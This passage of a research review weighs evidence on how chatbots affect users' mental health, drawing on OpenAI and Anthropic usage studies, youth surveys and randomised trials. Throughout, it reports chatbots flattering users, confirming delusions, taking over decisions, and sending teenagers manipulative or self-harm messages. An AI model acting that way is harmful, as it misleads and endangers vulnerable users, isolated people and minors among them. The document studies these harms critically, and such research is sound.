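Emotional use is also different from harm. A widower who tells ChatGPT every evening that he misses his wife would rank near the top for several labels, but the habit might leave him better or worse off. Among the roughly 400 users with both survey answers and labels, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the labels more often, which suggests that the labels measure something real. OpenAI concluded that the effects of emotional use may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages.

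The study is now mostly of historical interest because its data predate the sycophantic update of April 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users have since grown from just over 400 million to the 1.2 billion that OpenAI cited in September 2026. OpenAI's later figures are the kind of averages it had warned about. Gizmodo reports that about 2% of messages in the company's 2025 usage study were companionship or social-emotional conversation. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that the October 2025 estimates of distress count users, but the estimates don't show how unevenly the flagged conversations are spread among those users.

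### Risk by topic and by the user's state

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of what they call disempowerment, in which Claude could distort a user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. Each kind had severe potential in 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations, and distortion of reality was the most common, at 0.076%.

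Counting moderate cases gives a much larger total. The researchers analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting reality, 7,883 for distorting moral judgements and 13,172 for distorting decisions. If these counts are complete, between 0.9% and 1.9% of all conversations fell into at least one group, depending on how much the groups overlap.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate was about 5% for society and culture and for health, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. Claude's average is therefore low partly because so much of its traffic is coding. A chatbot used mainly for companionship could have a much higher average even if it behaved the same way as Claude on every topic.

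The 8% is not a rate of harm. A user can reach the moderate grade by regularly asking Claude what to do about important decisions, as many people do during a break-up, and some of them get good advice.

Risk rises with the user's vulnerability, attachment and reliance, but part of that rise may come from how the categories are defined. A user counts as moderately reliant if they take many of their problems to Claude, and a conversation has moderate potential for taking over decisions if the user regularly delegates significant ones. Those are nearly the same behaviour, and the same model graded both from the same transcript. The link with vulnerability is more informative, because a person can be in acute distress without handing any decision to a chatbot.

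About 31,000 conversations, or 2% of the sample, showed moderate or severe vulnerability. Most of these users seemed to have some human support, such as a therapist from whom they hid their symptoms, and more had robust support than had none. Most showed no explicit sign of self-harm risk. In about a quarter of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's other support had collapsed. So some of the people at risk are completely isolated, but most probably are not.

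The conversations that distorted reality mostly resemble the delusional spirals in the donated logs. Claude usually confirmed beliefs the user already held and seldom made things up. Conversations in which Claude acted as moral judge or decision-maker were more often stable, with the user returning for similar verdicts. These proportions are estimates because a model coded summaries of groups of conversations, and the researchers applied each group's code to every conversation in it.

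### Potential and actual harm

Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her boyfriend's short replies mean that he despises her, and Claude says they clearly do. The conversation has the potential to distort her view of reality, whatever she does next. If she later tells Claude that she broke up with him because of its answer, the researchers would call the distortion actualised.

They looked for such signs in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They found actualised distortion of reality in 0.048% of all conversations and none of moral judgements. They found actualised distortion of actions in 0.018%, typically a message that Claude had drafted and the user regretted sending. Based on the counts above, about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting reality showed signs that the user had adopted the false belief or acted on it. For actions,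 the figure is about one in fifty.

These ratios exclude users who never told Claude what happened next. Most of the users who had adopted a distorted belief expressed continued belief and no regret. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, with consequences including financial loss and isolation. The published margin of error for the 0.048% figure, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only sampling error. The real uncertainty is much wider because the researchers had tuned the classifiers for actualised harm on a handful of examples.

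### Approval ratings and the rise in 2025

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to potentially distorting conversations. Where harm appeared to have occurred, users who had adopted a distorted belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice gave much lower ones. A company that relied on complaints would therefore learn about actions users regretted, such as sending a text message, but miss delusions.

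The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a preference model, which supplies a reward signal in training. Selecting Claude's replies by the model's scores did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. This result is milder than the raw ratings would suggest, but it also means that this part of training did not reliably correct the problem.

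In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell towards the end of the year. The increase in potential for harm began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a change caused only by new models should have come quickly.

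A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain the trend either, because rates rose within those topics too. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Better models alone could have produced an increase, because if fewer people complained about broken code, personal conversations would have made up a larger share of rated conversations even if their number stayed the same.

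Rated conversations are not typical of Claude's traffic. In the researchers' tests, about 22% of them passed the first screen, compared with 7% of ordinary conversations. Even a real rise among rated conversations might not have occurred across all of Claude's traffic.

Reports of harm clustered between April and September 2025, at about the same time as the rise on Claude. GPT-4o and ChatGPT's memory are leading explanations for the cluster, but neither can explain the rise on Claude. If both trends are real, they are consistent with a cause common to several chatbots, such as people using them for more personal matters. If the Claude trend comes only from who rated conversations, it doesn't affect the evidence that GPT-4o contributed to the cluster.

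### From conversations to people

Anthropic's study counts conversations, not people, which limits what it can show about concentration. The roughly 1,140 conversations with severe potential for distorting reality could have come from as many people, or from a few hundred who each appeared several times. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at their rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Without the number of people involved, it is impossible to tell whether that means 76,000 people at some risk or far fewer at great risk.

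Like other per-conversation rates, these can miss warning signs spread over several chats. The researchers acknowledge that some inferences, especially about whether users act on Claude's advice, need context from several conversations.

Anthropic has since shown that it can tell users apart. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. The filter presumably kept one conversation per person and stopped heavy users from dominating the results, but it also discarded the repeat conversations that would have shown whether the same people kept having risky ones.

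About 38,000 of the remaining conversations asked for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate also doubled from 9% to 18% when users pushed back. People who argue hardest for their own version of events, as someone with a fixed delusion is likely to do, may therefore get the least resistance.

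Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in conversations about relationships. In the test, the models continued real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, so the result shows how the models handle difficult cases, not how many users encounter them. The study does not break down results by user vulnerability or report the number of sycophantic conversations per user.

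Such a count seems technically feasible. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers linked labels to internal user identifiers without reading the chats or storing their content for the study. Anthropic's researchers have labels for delusional content and dependence. A company could draw a random sample of users, apply those labels to everything each user wrote over three months, and publish how many users had no severe conversations, one, or twenty. Anthropic would have to plan this in advance because it keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, which is also why its historical analysis had to rely on rated conversations.

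Outsiders can check the methods but not the results. Both teams published their classifier instructions, so another company could apply them to its own traffic. Academics could also test them on donated chats like those that Moore and colleagues collected, though such donors are too unusual a group to show how common risky conversations are. MIT's part in the OpenAI study was not an independent check of the platform figures, because its researchers advised on the survey and helped to run the trial, while OpenAI's staff built the classifiers and analysed the platform data.

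An auditor would need access to the labels for each account to measure how concentrated the flagged conversations are. The auditor would also need permission to read a sample of conversations, with the users' consent, to estimate how many flags are false alarms. That estimate matters most for the rarest and most serious labels.

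## Surveys of minors, heavy users and people with symptoms

Company logs seldom show a user's age, diagnosis or number of friends. Researchers can ask about these in surveys, which are therefore the best evidence on whether people at higher risk use chatbots more than others, or use them differently. People at higher risk seem to differ mostly in how they use chatbots. Young adults with signs of psychosis risk, for example, are no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, but they use chatbots more often and are more likely to regard one as a therapist or a friend. It is much harder to show from a survey that a chatbot made anyone worse.

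### What minors use chatbots for

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 64% used chatbots, mostly to look things up, do schoolwork or have fun. Only 16% had ever used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. EMARKETER's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week* reports that 16% of the teenagers in Pew's research used chatbots several times a day or almost constantly.

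Minors don't stand out in their use of chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that one in ten American adults had used a chatbot for this purpose as of February 2026. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

The best-known figure for minors is much higher. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, announced in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. That is more than the share Pew found a few months later for chatbots of every kind, so it can't be a count of teenagers using apps such as Replika. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) quotes the survey's definition, "digital friends or characters you can text or talk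 with whenever you want", which covered ChatGPT and Claude as well as Character.AI. A teenager who had once chatted with ChatGPT about a film could reasonably have said yes. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* puts daily use at 13%. That is a better guide to how many minors might have a companion in the ordinary sense, though it relies on the same loose definition.

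Other surveys differ almost as much, depending on the question.

| Survey | Ages | Date | What young people said they had done | Share of all asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 13–17 | April–May 2025 | Used an "AI companion", including ChatGPT | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Had casual conversations with a chatbot | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
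| RAND Corporation | 12–21 | 2025 | Asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 19% |
| Common Sense Media's census | 9–17 | March 2026 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |

The last row comes from the newest of these surveys, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It found that 37% of the children who used AI, or about 32% of all 1,204 children, discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Use for emotional support probably did not nearly triple between October and March, since "discussing feelings or personal problems" is a wider category that could include asking how to apologise to a friend. The survey also covered AI tools of every kind and counted children who did this less than once a month. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites another survey, in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for "personal and relational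 support".

Only the RAND study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics*, had a similar earlier survey for comparison. The share of people aged 12 to 21 who asked chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2025, or about 8.2 million people, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026). Most of them asked only occasionally. Just 5.8% asked daily or nearly daily, which is 1.1% of everyone in that age group, or a little under half a million people. If harm from this kind of use is concentrated among its heaviest users, these are the people to study, but they would make up only about one in 90 respondents in a general survey.

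In the RAND study, 91.7% of young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice rated it somewhat or very helpful. Approval is weak evidence of safety, as the ratings of Claude conversations suggest, but some of the advice presumably did help. According to Awesome Capital's *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots* (2026), 63.3% had not discussed this use with anyone. Lawsuits and relatives' reports may miss such use because they depend on somebody else noticing. Many of these young people were also getting professional care, as The Washington Times (2026) notes, so chatbot use doesn't show that a young person has no other help.

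### The 9% with the greatest emotional needs

Surgo Health, a research company, surveyed 1,340 Americans aged 13 to 24 in October and November 2025 and grouped them by their use of AI and their circumstances. According to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, 9% of young AI users were "emotionally entangled superusers", the group becoming most dependent on AI and perhaps served worst by it. Young people who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely as others to be in this group. Discrimination, money problems and a lack of family support also made reliance on AI for emotional support more likely.

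The 9% figure for superusers is probably a share of all the young people surveyed, including those who don't use AI. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* lists six groups, four of which make up 58% of the total. MindSite News puts the other two at 10% or less each, and the one-fifth of young people who don't use AI account for most of the rest. Superusers would then be about 11% of AI users, or about 120 respondents, so estimates for subgroups within them are imprecise.

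The name "superusers" is also misleading. According to the Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity that worked with Surgo Health, two of the six groups use AI more often than the superusers but don't have the same emotional difficulties. The foundation concludes that frequency alone is a poor guide to risk or benefit. The finding that superusers have the greatest needs may also be partly circular, because the researchers appear to have included emotional vulnerability in their description of the group. The link with bullying is more informative if they didn't use bullying to form the groups.

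In a second study, Surgo Health looked at the 12% who had used AI for their mental health, or about 160 people. The Jed Foundation reports that 65% of them turned to AI because they had nobody they trusted to confide in. Half felt neutral or negative about the support, and a third wished they hadn't used AI for this, according to the foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care*. Those who relied on AI alone were more likely to report neutral or negative experiences than those who also had professional help.

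The Surgo Health result looks hard to reconcile with the 91.7% in the RAND study who found the advice helpful. But RAND counted "somewhat helpful" as a good rating, while Surgo Health grouped neutral answers with the bad ones, so a lukewarm user could count as positive in one survey and negative in the other. If the Surgo Health result is right, the people with the fewest alternatives got the least from the chatbot. But people with no other support may also have had more serious problems to begin with, which would have made them harder for anyone to help.

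### Harms reported by younger teenagers

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study cyberbullying, asked 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of bad experience with chatbots. Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* reports that 47.1% had experienced at least one. A chatbot had asked 32.3% for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and 23.1% had felt manipulated or pressured. Chatbots had sent messages promoting self-harm to 14.7% and messages promoting suicide to 13.0%.

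Thirteen-year-olds reported several of these harms at higher rates than older teenagers, although they were about as likely to have used a chatbot, so more use doesn't obviously explain the gap. Younger teenagers may choose different chatbots, use them differently or be less able to dismiss the same reply. They may also interpret the survey questions differently.

The overall rates are probably too high. Neuroscience News describes the 47.1% both as a share of all the teenagers surveyed and as a share of those who had used a chatbot. Only 60.2% had used one, so if the figure covers all the teenagers, 78% of users had a bad experience. In the Common Sense Media census, 17% of young chatbot users said that a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. A list of 13 specific experiences will prompt more memories than one general question, but some teenagers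 also choose alarming answers for fun. Even if only a few percent did that, they would greatly inflate the reported rates of the rarest and most serious harms. They could also create a false impression that harms are concentrated, because the same people would seem to have suffered all of them.

### Young adults with signs of psychosis risk

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) compares people with and without early symptoms of psychosis. In July 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and kept 952 after checking their answers. Participants completed a 21-item screening questionnaire about unusual experiences, such as odd beliefs or fleeting hallucinations, and how distressing these were. The 267 people (28%)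 with a distress score of 20 or more formed the elevated-risk group.

About 90% of that group had used generative AI, against 88% of the others, a negligible difference. But among users, the elevated-risk group used it more intensively. Buck and Maheux express the differences as odds ratios, which divide one group's odds by the other's. In the elevated-risk group, 53 people used AI several times a day and 188 didn't, so the odds were 53 ÷ 188, or 0.28. In the low-risk group, the odds were 60 ÷ 544, or 0.11. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.56.

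An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. For common behaviours, reading an odds ratio as "times as likely" exaggerates the gap, as the last two columns show.

| Answer | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 | 2.2 |
| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 | 1.9 |
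| Used AI on the day of the survey | 42.7% | 30.5% | 1.70 | 1.4 |
| Typical session over 30 minutes | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 | 1.3 |
| Regards AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 | 2.1 |
| Regards AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 | 1.8 |
| Learns from AI how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.32 | 5.4 |

The gap in session length could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 2.08, which includes 1. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists use of more than 30 minutes a day among the significant results. The people at elevated risk came back more often but did not clearly stay longer, which is some evidence against very long sessions being typical of this group. The analysis put everyone above 30 minutes in one category, so it could not show whether a few people had eight-hour sessions.

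The survey also gives a rough measure of concentration. People at elevated risk were 28% of AI users but 47% of those who used AI several times a day, and 68% of those who said AI told them how others were working to harm them. But heavy use is a poor way to identify people at elevated risk. Of the 241 AI users in that group, 188 did not use AI several times a day. A safeguard aimed at people who did would miss 78% of the group, and more than half of the people it reached would be at low risk.

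Agreement with the statements about delusions ranged from 13.3% to 30.7% in the elevated-risk group. These figures are less alarming than they sound, partly because some people who agree with the most popular statement, that AI systems are at bottom an attempt by powerful people to control the world, are expressing a political opinion. In the low-risk group, 14.7% also agreed with it. The statements also resemble the symptoms on the screening questionnaire, so someone who suspects that others are plotting against him is likely to say so in both places, whether or not a chatbot has encouraged him. Buck and Maheux acknowledge this overlap, and they didn't ask how the chatbot had replied.

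A high score means that a clinician would be more likely to find a real risk, not that the person is already a patient. Far fewer than 28% of young adults will ever develop a psychotic disorder, so the survey shows how a large, mildly troubled group uses AI. The few who will become seriously ill could behave quite differently.

### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and three colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI, a companion product. Of these users, 237 donated chat histories, with 464,687 messages in total. The researchers measured well-being with six questions about topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and social support.

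Users who talked to chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but the 11.8% of the sample who named companionship as their main reason for using them reported lower well-being. The gap was 0.48 after adjustment for intensity, age, sex and relationship status, almost the same as the gap between single people and those with partners (0.47). The paper describes these numbers as standardised, meaning in units of the typical spread between people, but the model's baseline of 4.57 suggests they are points on the original well-being scale. The gap is moderate in either case.

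Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap was wider among intensive users. Leaving out the adjustments, their model is roughly:

well-being = 4.57 + 0.30 × intensity − 0.40 × companionship − 0.31 × intensity × companionship

Intensity is measured from the average, and companionship is 1 for people who named it as their main reason for using chatbots and 0 for everyone else. For users who didn't name companionship, each step up in intensity goes with a rise of 0.30 in well-being. For companionship users, the change is 0.30 − 0.31, or about zero. The gap between the two groups therefore widens with intensity, but the result doesn't show that companionship users feel worse the more they talk to chatbots.

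Disclosing personal things to the chatbot is a more worrying sign. Among companionship users, well-being fell by about 0.30 for each step up in self-disclosure, while among others it rose slightly. But neither this pattern nor the one for intensity held when the researchers identified companionship users from people's own descriptions of their chatbots. By that measure, 51.0% of the sample were companionship users, more than four times as many as had named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. The positive link between intensity and well-being is also open to doubt, because the intensity scale partly measures how proud people are of using chatbots and how well chatbots fit into their daily lives. Contented users may therefore score higher for the same number of hours.

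People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. If chatbots made up for missing friends, the link between companionship use and lower well-being should have been weaker among isolated people, but the researchers found no sign of that. They also did not show that companionship use made isolated people worse off. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* claims that users with few friends felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots, but each person answered the survey only once, so it could not measure a change in loneliness.

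### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

In the Common Sense Media census, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. AI use could be making children lonely, lonely children could be turning to AI, or something else, such as a recent move to a new school, could be causing both. Any of these could produce the same percentages.

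The census also shows that loneliness was only weakly concentrated among daily users, who were 24% of the children and, by the published shares, about 29% of the lonely ones. Reported dependence was more concentrated. Daily users were 28% of the children who used AI but nearly 60% of those who said that a month without it would be hard. This is partly to be expected, since people usually miss what they do every day, and many of these children may have been thinking of their homework.

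Repeated surveys of the same people let researchers check whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use, or the reverse. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed people every four months for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries took part and that 979 completed all four surveys. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who had increased their social use tended to feel more isolated four months after that.

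Only half of this apparent vicious circle held up on a broader measure of social connection. Feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. The second effect rests on a single question about emotional isolation, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

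*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, including many from the period of the same team's earlier study, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later, even after adjustment for how they had used them at first. Someone who begins with role-play for fun may therefore come to use a chatbot as a companion.

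Well-being changed much less. Intensity of use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The link was indirect (−0.03), as people who used chatbots intensively at the start still did so at the end, and those people had lower well-being. A user who started well above average in intensity would be only slightly worse off a year later. Heavy users spent less time with other people, which seemed to explain most of the link.

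This doesn't settle whether heavier chatbot use or lower well-being came first. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the same pattern would appear if users became depressed between surveys, then withdrew from other people and used chatbots more. Their models also didn't test whether early well-being predicted later chatbot use, as reverse causation would imply. In addition, 62.9% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left Prolific. The most intensive chatbot users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. A statistical correction reduces the resulting bias but can't recover the missing answers.

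Only random assignment can rule out reverse causation by design. The first experiments suggest that chatbots may leave some people lonelier. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes one of them, a four-week study of more than 12,000 French adults.

### People whom surveys miss

Surveys of minors usually reach them through their parents. Pew's teenagers all lived with their parents, who belonged to an existing survey panel, and SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) describes a similar method. These surveys miss children in care, runaways and children whose parents refuse to take part, and some of these children are probably at high risk. Asking parents instead doesn't help much, since only about half of those in Pew's survey said their teenager used chatbots. Samples from Prolific have a different bias, because people who earn money on a website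 are likely to be unusually comfortable online.

Hospital patients, people in acute psychosis and people who have died do not fill in questionnaires. Most surveys are also too small to include enough people with severe symptoms to study. At OpenAI's estimated weekly rate of 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania, Pew's sample of 1,458 teenagers would include about one with such signs, too few to estimate whether these users are younger, lonelier or online more often than the rest.

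## Randomised experiments on chatbot use and sycophancy

Randomised experiments avoid the surveys' problem of reverse causation because people are randomly assigned a chatbot or an amount of use, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 show that chatbots that flatter users or seek a relationship with them change what ordinary adults believe and want. These experiments provide little evidence about severe harm because most followed a few hundred or a few thousand adults for a month or less.

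### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Alongside its analysis of heavy voice users, OpenAI ran a trial with the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers enrolled 2,539 American adults and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to talk about anything they liked, answer a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), or discuss a daily impersonal one. The trial was completed by 981 people, about 109 in each of the nine combinations.

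Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness (scored 1 to 4), socialising with real people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts the rest of life (1 to 5). The table gives differences in scale points at the end of the trial, adjusted for each person's starting score, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. A dash means no significant difference appears in the paper's main results. The last row gives the standard deviation (the typical spread between people) at the start of the trial.

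| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal prompts against free choice | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily time | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Spread between people at the start | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

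The effects of mode and topic are small. The largest is that people who used an engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, by about 0.15 of the spread between people, although one might expect a warm, human-sounding voice to increase dependence. Fang and colleagues found that people who typed disclosed more about themselves than people who spoke, perhaps because typing is more private.

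The researchers adjusted even these results for time spent, which the assigned mode had itself changed, so they are not purely random comparisons. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day and people with text averaged 4.35. Someone in the text group who spent six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, and comparing her with a typical member of the engaging-voice group brings back the differences between people that random assignment had removed. The adjustment probably makes the voice modes look better than they should, since longer use was associated with worse outcomes.

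The trial also lacked a comparison group that used no chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less by the end, but holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes.

### Time spent was a choice

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial worse off on all four measures. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* divides the same participants into tenths by total use. Participants in the highest tenths socialised significantly less than at the start and had higher dependence and problematic use.

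This pattern may not be a dose effect, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. It is a correlation within a trial, open to the same objections as a survey correlation. People who socialised less at the start used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The correlation between time spent using it and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounts for less than 5% of the variation in that change.

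Even the heaviest users in the trial used the chatbot lightly compared with people in the case reports. The top user averaged 27.65 minutes a day, far below the eight-hour sessions in the support-group survey. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use throughout and saw none, so the trial can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot all night.

### Who dropped out

About 61% of those who enrolled do not appear in the results. Some quit, and the researchers removed others under fixed rules, for example for missing the daily task three days in a row, averaging fewer than ten messages per session, or returning a survey more than 72 hours late. The nine groups ended up similar in size, the smallest with 99 people, so no mode or topic seems to have lost far more people than the rest. But the groups might still not be comparable, because different kinds of people could have left each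 one. For instance, the engaging voice could have put off people it unsettled, while the text version bored those who were happiest.

For measuring severe harm, the exclusion rules are a bigger problem than participants quitting. Someone hospitalised with mania would miss three daily tasks and be removed from the data for that alone. If this had happened to 1% of the 1,558 people missing from the analysis, the rate of such hospitalisations would have been about 0.6% among everyone enrolled but still zero among the people analysed.

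### One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

Experiments on sycophancy are shorter and find much larger effects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two, participants imagined being a person whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds with a chatbot instructed either to endorse or to criticise what they had done. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

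The table shows how much the sycophantic replies shifted people's answers on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
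| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Neither a friendly style nor telling people that an AI had written the reply significantly changed these effects. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies as better and were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to this willingness to return, which is much milder than being unable to get through the day without a chatbot.

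Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The gap between the groups may therefore reflect agreement making people more stubborn, criticism making them more contrite, or both. The researchers also measured intentions, minutes after a single conversation, and did not follow up to see who had apologised.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, not only people who are already vulnerable. Their results give some support to this for mild effects. A tiny group of gullible people could not have produced the average shift of 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, because nobody can move more than six points. At least 17% of participants must have moved, and the true share is surely much higher. But the study tested traits such as demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and someone who is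 becoming psychotic might react to the same flattery in a completely different way.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default replies affected them much as a run of confirming examples would, leaving them more confident but no closer to the truth. Theories of delusional spirals assume this mechanism, and here it appeared in people with no reason to hold a strange belief. But a delusion is by definition hard to give up, unlike a false theory about a laboratory puzzle.

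### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the chatbot's personality and followed people for longer. They found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour such as warmth, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. They added or subtracted this direction in different amounts to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very affectionate. Users could not persuade the extreme versions to change their manner, as they can when a written instruction sets it.

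Each of 2,028 British adults was randomly assigned one version of the chatbot, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional topics and half government policy. About 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end, with no sign that any version caused more people to drop out, so drop-out is a much smaller worry than in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

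Compared with people using the colder versions, people using the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when the week's conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100), felt more understood (by 10) and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by 6). Their emotional and social health was no better or worse. The appeal of the warmer versions faded over the month, while sadness at parting grew. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version and was lower with the most affectionate one. The researchers' scoring places typical models released in 2025 near that peak.

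The versions may have differed in sycophancy as well as warmth. In tests over a slightly wider range of warmth settings than the trial used, the model's rate of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to the model agreeing with users.

Kirk and colleagues also tested memory by giving half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Memory had almost no effect on appeal, well-being or future demand, although users clearly noticed the difference. This weakens the case that ChatGPT's memory caused the cluster of delusions in mid-2025, at least if memory affects everyone in the same way. The experiment does not settle the question, because ten minutes of use a day among the general public is very different from a delusional spiral.

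The researchers then looked for participants whose responses resembled the beginnings of addiction, in that they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern appeared in 23% of participants. It was more common with the warmer versions, by about one extra person in every 23, or one in every 11 among people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot. These figures are based on participants' ratings, and no one received a diagnosis. The researchers sorted every participant into one of four patterns, so someone whose sadness rose by a point or two while her liking fell slightly would probably count.

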